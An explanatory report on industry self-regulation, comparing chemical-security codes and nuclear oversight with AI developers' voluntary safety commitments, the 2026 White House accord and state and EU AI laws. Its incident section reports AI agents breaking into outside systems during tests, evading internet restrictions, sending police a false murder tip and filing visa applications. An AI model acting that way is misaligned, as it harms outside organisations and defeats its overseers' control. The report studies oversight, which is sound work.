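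Chemical companies share a reputation too, but a farm supplier that stores fertiliser may not think of itself as part of the chemical industry, and the public would probably not close every warehouse after an accident at one. Gunningham thought Responsible Care might be one of the few cases where an industry's interest was close enough to the public's for self-regulation to work. He warned that pressure for short-term profit and the different interests of smaller companies could undermine it. Australia's chemical association covered 85 percent of the industry by volume but only about 40 percent of the industry as a whole, and the imbalance was similar in the United States.

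Having few sites also makes close supervision affordable. Each of INPO's monitoring leaders follows about six nuclear stations. At that rate, the 3,242 chemical sites that CFATS covered in June 2023 would have needed about 540 leaders. Most chemical sites are simpler than a reactor, so the true number would be lower, but companies would still have to pay voluntarily for a large organisation.

INPO's methods would be harder to apply to security. Inspectors can use a plant's unplanned shutdowns and equipment failures to judge each month whether its safety is slipping, but attacks are too rare to be used to judge its security in the same way. INPO lists nine functional areas for its peer reviews, and security against attack is not among them.

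The NRC has meanwhile begun to scale back its oversight. In March 2026 it adopted changes that, with others made or proposed, cut its routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The agency cited the industry's better performance, new technology, an act of Congress and an executive order. In April it decided to stop leading the mock attacks that test plants' guards. By 2028 plant owners will run them while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

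The NRC says it is removing inspections that found little, which is a sensible use of inspectors' time. But good performance under strict oversight is weak evidence about performance under lighter oversight. The commission that proposed an INPO for oil never meant it to replace government inspection. Its co-chairman, William Reilly, said that any new body would add to strong federal regulation, and the commission described industry self-policing to the House Natural Resources Committee as a supplement to government enforcement.

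### Codes that keep a law away

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) offers one explanation of why companies adopt a code that no law requires. Campaigning for a law takes money and effort, so companies can discourage a campaign by improving enough on their own that a law would add too little to make it worthwhile.

Suppose a law would bring the public $10 million in benefits, and a campaign for it would cost $4 million and have a 50 percent chance of success. The expected benefit is $5 million, so the campaign is worth the cost. If the industry adopts a code that provides $2 million of those benefits, the law would add only $8 million. The campaign's expected benefit falls to $4 million, which no longer exceeds its cost.

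The code has to be stronger when a law is more likely. If the campaign for a law had an 80 percent chance of success, the code would need to provide $5 million in benefits to prevent it. If the chance fell to 40 percent, the campaign would not happen even if the industry did nothing. In this model, companies would have little reason to keep paying for the code as the threat of a law faded.

The three economists found that toxic emissions fell faster in US states where more people belonged to conservation groups. They treated membership as a sign that regulation was more likely, but it may also reflect other kinds of local pressure, so the finding is only suggestive.

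The theory only partly fits chemical security. The ACC adopted its code while Congress was considering bills, and Gunningham writes that the industry wanted Responsible Care to "take the heat out of demands for stricter government regulation". But the ACC later asked for a federal law, which an association trying to prevent any law would not do. It may have wanted a law that recognised its code before Congress passed one that did not.

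### Rules that companies write and governments enforce

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, proposed a system that still relies on companies' knowledge but adds legal force. Each company writes its own rules, the regulator approves them or sends them back, and breaking an approved rule is an offence. The company's own compliance staff do most of the checking, and they must tell the regulator if managers overrule them.

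The regulator starts with persuasion. If that fails, it moves to warnings, fines, prosecution, and finally suspension or revocation of the company's licence. It returns to milder measures when the company cooperates. Most companies should never get past the first steps, because they know what the later ones are. Regulators need several steps because a company will not believe a threat to close a city's only water plant over a missing form.

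CFATS worked in a similar way, although government inspectors did the checking and DHS rarely went beyond persuasion. That could mean the threat of enforcement was working or that owners had learned not to fear it.

After the law expired in 2023, DHS could only try to persuade owners. Careful owners may follow its advice anyway, but the system existed for the others, who can easily ignore advice when there is no possible penalty. Companies can also start ignoring advice while a law is still in force, if they notice that the regulator has stopped using its stronger penalties.

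### Rules that require a plan

Regulators can also require companies to write a plan but let them decide what goes in it. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, argue that this suits problems where companies differ widely and the regulator cannot easily measure results. Managers know their own sites better than any official, and having to plan makes them use that knowledge. Security seems a good candidate because sites vary and attacks are rare, which makes results hard to measure.

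How much a planning rule achieves depends on what companies do after they write the plan. The EPA's accident-prevention rule requires chemical sites to write a plan and carry it out. Massachusetts adopted a weaker requirement in 1989. According to Coglianese and Nash, campaigners seemed likely to win a ban or phase-out of many toxic chemicals, but industry negotiated a planning law instead. Companies must study how they use toxic chemicals, write a plan to use less, and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but they do not have to follow the plan.

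The Massachusetts law has some advantages over a purely voluntary code. It applies to companies that would never have joined one, and a manager who has to study how a site uses a chemical may find a cheaper way of working. But security planning rarely saves money unless a site can stop using a dangerous chemical.

A planning law stays in force when the threat of a stricter law fades, but the planning can become a formality. Managers who fear a ban have a reason to look hard for alternatives. Without that fear, they can meet the same legal duty with a minimal plan that they never use. The self-certified risk assessments under the 2018 water law are especially vulnerable to this problem.

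### When the government recognises a private code

Chemical security has also combined codes with law. Congress allowed DHS to accept an "alternative security program" under CFATS, including one written by a private body, if DHS judged that it met the law's requirements. A company could use its association's format instead of the standard government plan, but DHS still had to approve the company's plan, and inspectors still visited.

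The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits the damages that sellers of approved anti-terrorism products and services may have to pay after a terrorist attack, and it generally protects their customers from lawsuits too. DHS has extended this protection to the ACC's Security Code. This gives companies a reason to follow the code whether or not the public notices, and it may attract firms that care little about the industry's reputation.

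Liability protection can also weaken a company's reasons to spend on security. In the earlier example, a $1 million upgrade saves the company $400,000 in harm to itself, leaving it with a net loss of $600,000. If half of that harm would come from lawsuits and the law protects the company from them, the net loss from upgrading rises to $800,000. The protection benefits the public on balance only if the code requires enough in return and somebody checks that members follow it.

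The main objection to recognition is that it lets an industry write its own rules. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self-Regulation* makes this argument about offshore drilling, criticizing the British "safety case" system as essentially self-regulation that leaves the difficult work to oil companies instead of regulators. The companies that know most about a danger also pay to reduce it, so they have a reason to write rules that cost little. Once a regulator accepts those rules, a company can answer any complaint by saying it meets an official standard.

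Supporters can reply that writing a standard and approving it are separate jobs. DHS could reject a private programme that fell short of CFATS. The NRC accepts that the industry's training accreditation board upholds standards that satisfy a federal rule, but the board includes former NRC executives, and NRC staff may observe its work. Gunningham reached a similar position on Responsible Care, arguing that industry and government should share regulation, with outsiders overseeing both.

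That reply is sound as long as the government can still find out what companies are doing. The NRC already relies on INPO for some of its data about plants, and it will soon have fewer hours to inspect the plants itself. DHS, which gave the ACC's code legal protection, has a bigger problem because since July 2023 it has had no power under CFATS to enter a member's plant and check whether the company follows the code.

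## Have AI developers kept their voluntary safety and security commitments?

AI developers have kept many of their promises to test their models and publish the results. They have given much less evidence that they protect the models from theft, and four leading companies have weakened earlier promises to stop if a model became too dangerous. In 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached outside systems without permission, and some of the affected organisations learned of it only months later. Both companies then paused part of their work, which is better evidence of good faith than their published policies.

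### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. One commitment was to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", in which staff and outsiders try to make a model cause harm so that the company can fix the problem before release. Another was to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model.

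The July version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders might never have had to do anything. In September the White House changed the commitments to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The framework had to set limits on severe risks, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those limits. Companies write their own frameworks and can revise them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such frameworks or were writing them.

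In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models before release. It asks developers for a month of early access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the arrangement as voluntary. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, which is unsurprising if they can decline the request.

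### Fifty-three percent

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who report flaws. They searched the companies' own documents up to the end of 2024 and gave a point only if a document showed that the company had taken the action in question. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-question pairs and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

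The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came top with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies that make no images or sound got full marks for the promise to label AI-generated images and sound. Without those points, the average would be about 50 percent.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues asked whether each company described its cyber security for the weights, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited which staff could reach the weights. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points out of three. The paper's summary gives the average as 17 percent, but its results section gives 22.9 percent. The higher figure can't be right, because with 11 companies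 at zero and none above two points, the average can't exceed 21 percent.

Some of the zeros are less of a concern than others. Several of the companies mainly use or sell other developers' models and have few weights of their own to protect. Meta was giving away the weights of its main models, though the promise still applied to weights it had not yet released.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their outside red-teaming covered every kind of risk named in the commitment. They were also the only companies credited with sharing information with the government, because their agreements gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models.

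The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. As with Responsible Care, the gap may only reflect which companies join, since the forum's members are among the largest developers. The first seven companies to sign also scored much higher than the next eight, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments matched what those seven were already doing.

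### What public documents miss

Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could therefore have kept its other promises and still scored zero on them. This is especially likely for model weights, because describing the defences in detail might help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that at least one company had published enough to earn a point on each of the three questions about weights. The others could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

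Scoring from documents can also make a company look better than it is. Wang and colleagues left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so the companies controlled all the evidence. A company also got credit for a helpful step even if its other actions worked against that step. Meta, for example, earned a point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse material.

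A document can show that a company has a security programme, but it rarely shows how well the programme works, and it can't show what the company would have done without the commitment. The White House created no system for monitoring the promises in 2023, so nobody could supply this missing information.

### The 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses somewhat broader evidence. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered public material up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas using 37 indicators, which they weighted by their own judgement.

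| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The clearest broken promise is the one to publish a framework. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments, but two years later the institute found that it had published no framework. The institute also told Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full one.

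The frameworks that do exist often leave it unclear who can stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group. The institute couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without senior executives' agreement. It found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a decision about release.

These grades measure more than whether companies keep their promises. The experts applied their own standards of good practice, which are stricter than what most companies have promised, so a company could keep every promise and still get a poor grade. The indicators also include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence.

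Like the earlier scoring, the index is limited to what somebody has disclosed. Anthropic's models had breached outside organisations during tests dating back to April 2026, but the company did not disclose this until 30 July, so the experts who ranked it first on June's evidence could not have known about the breaches.

### The promise to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

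The reason for this condition is competition. If Anthropic stopped and a rival with a similar model carried on, the dangerous capability would still be developed, perhaps by a less careful company, and Anthropic would lose money and influence over how the industry develops. This is a serious argument, and it would apply to any developer whose rivals were close behind.

But developers are also most tempted to cut corners when the race is close. Suppose two companies are level, and each has promised to pause only if it has a significant lead. Neither will pause, even if both believe their next model is dangerous. Since they can't both be ahead, the condition can never require both to pause. The Seoul commitment, which Anthropic had also signed, made no exception based on what competitors were doing.

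The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. One of its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) raises the concern that the companies' voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

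As an alternative, the companies have proposed pausing together. Anthropic and OpenAI announced within days of each other that they supported having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause too. According to the institute, each proposal depends on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms everyone can verify. None of the companies offered to pause first, and the proposals did not specify what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

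A company that weakens a promise before having to keep it has not technically broken it. A score based on the framework's current text would not reflect the change, or could even rise, because newer frameworks are generally longer and more detailed. For example, the institute credits Anthropic's framework with a commitment to outside audits, which are useful but serve a different purpose from a promise to stop.

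### Models that left the test

In July 2026, while taking a cyber security test, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI had connected it to its agents, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

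At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In October, Anthropic released a second report on less serious cases, including some on federal, state and local government websites, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. One Claude model had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a murder, and others had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department.

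| Incident | When it happened | When it came out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July |
| Claude models breach three organisations | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |
| A Claude model sends police a false tip | 18 July | Anthropic told the police on 7 October |
| A Claude model submits a visa application, one of 20 | May | Anthropic told officials on 8 October |

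According to the dates in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), Anthropic took 72 days to discover what its model had done in the Philadelphia case and another nine to tell the police. Nine days is slow for a possible murder lead, but the 72 days are more worrying because even an honest company can't warn anyone about an action it hasn't noticed.

Anthropic described the real-world impact of the October cases as "minimal", which seems fair, though it would not be for the earlier break-ins. A spam filter caught the false tip before any detective saw it. The State Department did not process the visa applications because they were incomplete, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

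Anthropic found the cases through its own search, which began in July with records of its cyber security tests and then widened to other tests in which a model could have reached the internet. A developer that never searched its records would have nothing to report, so the number of disclosed incidents is a poor way to compare companies. OpenAI has made similar disclosures. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* notes that OpenAI's agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

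It is unclear whether these incidents broke the 2023 commitments, which were mainly about making products safe before public release and protecting the company's own systems. The commitments did not clearly cover a model that enters someone else's system during a test. The companies had promised to test their models for dangerous cyber skills, and the most serious incidents happened during such tests, which were not adequately contained. The companies had also promised to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and other companies, but the commitments set no deadline for warning an organisation that a model had affected.

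### Pauses and a cancelled release

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. The pause covered models it was preparing for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

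On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, according to the Press Trust of India. The company also said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models used software tools, and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to the agents that had probed government websites over the summer.

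OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

Anthropic stopped its external cyber security tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). After the October disclosures, it also restricted some of its models' internet access during testing.

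These decisions delayed the companies' work in a competitive market, so they are stronger evidence of commitment than a published policy. They also show that a company can pause without a firm pledge, since Anthropic had dropped its own six months earlier. But the companies had selfish reasons to pause too, because another break-in could have led to lawsuits and stricter laws. Except for the shelved release, the decisions came after something had gone wrong outside the company. OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves what to pause and when to resume, and outsiders had to rely mostly on the companies' own accounts.

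Not every delay in 2026 is evidence that voluntary restraint works, because the government forced at least one. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 in June 2026, and within days the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to order the company to suspend it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces much of the text. It describes four layers of control:

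- The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator makes an independent assessment of the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the findings and makes sure that someone acts on them.

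The accord's content improves on the 2023 commitments. Each company must "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", both during training and after release, which directly addresses the summer's incidents. However, the accord sets no common standard for how good the controls have to be. The companies will meet to work out standards and best practices themselves.

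The accord has narrower coverage than the 2023 commitments. Only five of the 16 companies that signed those commitments also signed the accord, and Microsoft, Amazon and Apple are among the 11 that did not. Of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index, the five American companies signed, including xAI, which received an F in the index. The three Chinese companies and Mistral did not sign.

Verification depends on the outside auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what independence means. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or limit the audit to areas where it expects to do well, and still claim to have kept its promise. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would probably benefit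 from stricter rules, but she describes the gap accurately.

The accord has no penalty for a company that breaks it. Trump called it "morally binding", a phrase Duball used in the headline of *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. According to the accord's text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

### What has happened since

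The administration has since tried to give the accord more weight. On 4 October, Trump created a group of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal AI policy. Five days later, after Anthropic's second disclosure, the group told developers to report incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities and repair any harm. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) called this a mandate in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, and the group said the process was "not optional". But as PJ Media noted, the group's statement did not specify a penalty for failing to report, and without a legal power behind it, the demand is closer to a request.

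At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the group adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the group also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers. One of its leaders will build a system for developers to report breaches and other problems, and two other officials will run a working group on the accord. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

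The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the six companies. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as still "nonbinding". But the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they would introduce their controls. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes a weaker promise, that the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date to review compliance.

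An outsider could easily check whether a company has hired an auditor if the company names one. Checking whether the controls work will be harder, because under the four layers auditors report their findings to the company's board, and the company doesn't have to publish them. Wang and colleagues had recommended that companies publish a report on what they had done about each commitment six months after making it. For the accord, that would be the end of March 2027.

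## What do the AI laws require, and whom do they leave out?

By late 2026 the largest AI developers had legal duties as well as voluntary commitments. Most of the new laws require a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, but largely let the developer decide what to commit to. The European Union's AI Act also requires some safeguards directly. The main duties in California, New York and Illinois apply only to companies above two high thresholds, and the maximum fines are small compared with those companies' revenue.

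### The main laws

| Law | In effect | Threshold for the strictest duties | Who checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | More than 10²⁵ training operations | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | No routine inspector; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation |
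| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Same as California | A new state office; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Same as California | An independent auditor, every year | $1 million, then $3 million |

All four laws measure a model by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The American threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European one.

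The EU act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks, on the EU market. Article 53 requires these companies to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 51 presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the company to test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cyber security.

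The act doesn't specify what "adequate" means. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drew up in July 2025, supplies much of the detail. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the act still binds both companies.

California's SB 53 was the first of the three American laws. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover. They include how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights. When the company releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency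 Services within 15 days.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats most of California's wording but is slightly stricter about frameworks. They must describe "in detail" how a company "handles" each subject, while California's need only describe how the company "approaches" it. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is also much shorter than California's. Pozza, Scott and White call this difference a marked departure in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

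A large developer must also have a current disclosure statement on file before it can develop or operate a frontier model in New York, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The statement mainly gives names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the evidence of safety that a licence might require. Large developers share the cost of running the state office that enforces the act, which should make the office's budget steadier.

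Illinois modelled its law substantially on the other two, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. It added a compulsory annual audit.

### A safeguard or a promise

The American laws require a company to publish how it protects a model's weights and then do what it has published. They don't set specific safeguards, such as requiring two employees to approve every copy of the weights. A company that promises two-person approval and one that promises "reasonable controls" can both comply, although the first has promised much more.

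These laws still give legal force to a company's safety promises. A company that ignored its own safety framework used to risk only embarrassment, unless it had misled customers or investors. In California, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" now faces a civil penalty. It also breaks the law by making a materially false statement about following the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

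A company can still weaken the promise. Suppose it has promised to give outsiders two weeks to test each new model. If it releases a model after one week, the Attorney General can sue. But if it first changes the promise to one week, it can release the model after one week, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days of the change. The act sets no standard for the justification. The public might not learn of the change until after the release, though the report that comes with the model must describe the extent to which outsiders were involved.

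SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. Even if the pledge had been part of the framework the law required, Anthropic could have lawfully removed it by publishing the new version and its reasons. The law would have prohibited only changing the framework without publishing those, or breaking the pledge while it was still in the framework.

Framework laws may also discourage specific promises, because a state can more easily enforce a promise of two-person approval than one of "reasonable controls." The laws list ten subjects that a company must cover, but the list doesn't prevent the company from covering them vaguely.

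New York nearly prohibited developers from releasing models that they had themselves judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The original RAISE bill included this ban, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, but the amended law does not. In May 2026 Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill that would require the state to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 (New York State Senate, 2026). This would bring the law much closer to setting safeguards.

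### Who audits the developers, and who audits the auditors

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the company pays the auditor but can't tie the payment to the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

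The auditor decides whether the company has substantially complied with the act, which includes following its own framework, and assesses the company's internal controls. The act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework is strict enough, so a company that follows a weak one could still get a clean report.

Auditors are entitled to see unredacted documents, although the company can make them read these on its premises and restrict note-taking. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials also get a redacted copy, so they depend heavily on the auditor's judgement about anything the company has blacked out.

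California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026, but neither requires an AI developer to hire one. SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for officially designated "independent verification organizations". Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers don't have to use these organizations. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, also calls the framework voluntary. A developer might still want an audit because it would be relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sued over harm from its AI.

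The other law, AB 1405, regulates people who audit AI companies' compliance with state law. From January 2029, auditors must register with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They can't audit their own work, and they must keep their records for ten years. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose the registration. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. Legislators weakened this safeguard, and the final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit.

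The first compulsory AI audits begin in Illinois in 2028, a year before California's register opens. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, predicts that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit" (MLex, 2026). She may be right about voluntary audits, since the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026.

### What a $1 million fine can do

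New York's governor signed the RAISE Act with maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from the $10 million and $30 million the legislature had first passed, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The Illinois maximums are the same, according to Carahsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a vendor's summary that names the Attorney General as the only enforcer. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) also lists the state's emergency agency.

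The earlier penalty calculation shows how much the cut could matter. In that example, a safety upgrade left a company $600,000 worse off, so the expected penalty had to exceed that amount to make the upgrade worthwhile.

- With a $10 million fine, the chance of being caught must exceed 6 percent.
- With a $3 million fine, it must exceed 20 percent.
- With a $1 million fine, it must exceed 60 percent.

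A court could impose less than these maximum fines. Serious precautions, such as delaying a major release, would cost a leading developer far more than $600,000. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million.

The state fines apply per violation, so they could add up. A lawsuit would also embarrass the company and could help others who are suing it. But the financial penalties alone give a company much more reason to file a document than to hold back a profitable model.

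### Three invented developers

Three imaginary companies illustrate the thresholds. Alder is a large, established developer. Birch is a start-up with $6 billion from investors but few customers. Cedar is a profitable company that trains its models unusually efficiently.

| Company | Training operations | Last year's revenue | US state laws | EU act, if it sells there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 4 × 10²⁶ | $3 billion | Full duties | Systemic-risk duties |
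| Birch | 2 × 10²⁶ | $40 million | Basic duties | Systemic-risk duties |
| Cedar | 6 × 10²⁵ | $8 billion | None | Systemic-risk duties |

Birch may have a more powerful model than Cedar, and it has enough money to hire a large safety team. But because its revenue is below $500 million, it doesn't need a framework or an audit. It must publish a basic report on each new model, including its release date, languages and intended uses, but the report doesn't have to mention danger. Birch must also report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the fines in the California and New York acts apply only to large developers. If its revenue passes $500 million in 2027, it becomes a large developer in 2028.

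The state laws don't cover Cedar, however much it earns, because its model is below the computing threshold. Further training could change that, because it counts toward the model's total. Another 5 × 10²⁵ operations would bring that total to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and subject Cedar to the full duties.

California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". That is a good reason to exempt a company with little money and a weak model, but not to exempt Birch, which is small only by revenue. The legislature also acknowledged that smaller developers' models might become dangerous later. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

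A computing threshold is practical because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins, but nobody can reliably predict how dangerous the finished model will be. The EU keeps a threshold but also lets the Commission designate a model below it if the model is powerful enough.

### Other exclusions

Businesses that only use or host somebody else's model, or build applications on it, don't count as frontier developers in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They are left out because they didn't train the model and usually can't see much of how it works. But some risks depend on what the user connects a model to, and the user may know more about that than the developer.

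New York exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, as well as Empire AI, a research consortium. The EU act exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Legislators probably wanted to avoid burdening researchers who sell nothing to the public. Few universities could afford to train a model above 10²⁶ operations, so New York's exemption seems unlikely to matter soon.

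Military use falls outside the EU act because national security remains the responsibility of the member states. California's SB 53 excludes it less directly. The law doesn't count risks from the federal government's lawful activity as catastrophic risks, and it doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. States have limited power to regulate the federal government, so California had little choice. As a result, some of the most dangerous uses of AI receive no scrutiny under these laws.

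The state laws cover models that a company uses only internally, but keep most of the information from the public. A company has to publish a risk report only when it makes a model available for others to use, and giving outsiders access for testing doesn't count. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the company chooses the schedule, while in New York the state office has to agree to it. The state keeps these summaries confidential. The 2026 incidents began during internal tests and still affected outsiders, contrary to the usual argument for lighter rules, which is that an unreleased model can't hurt the public.

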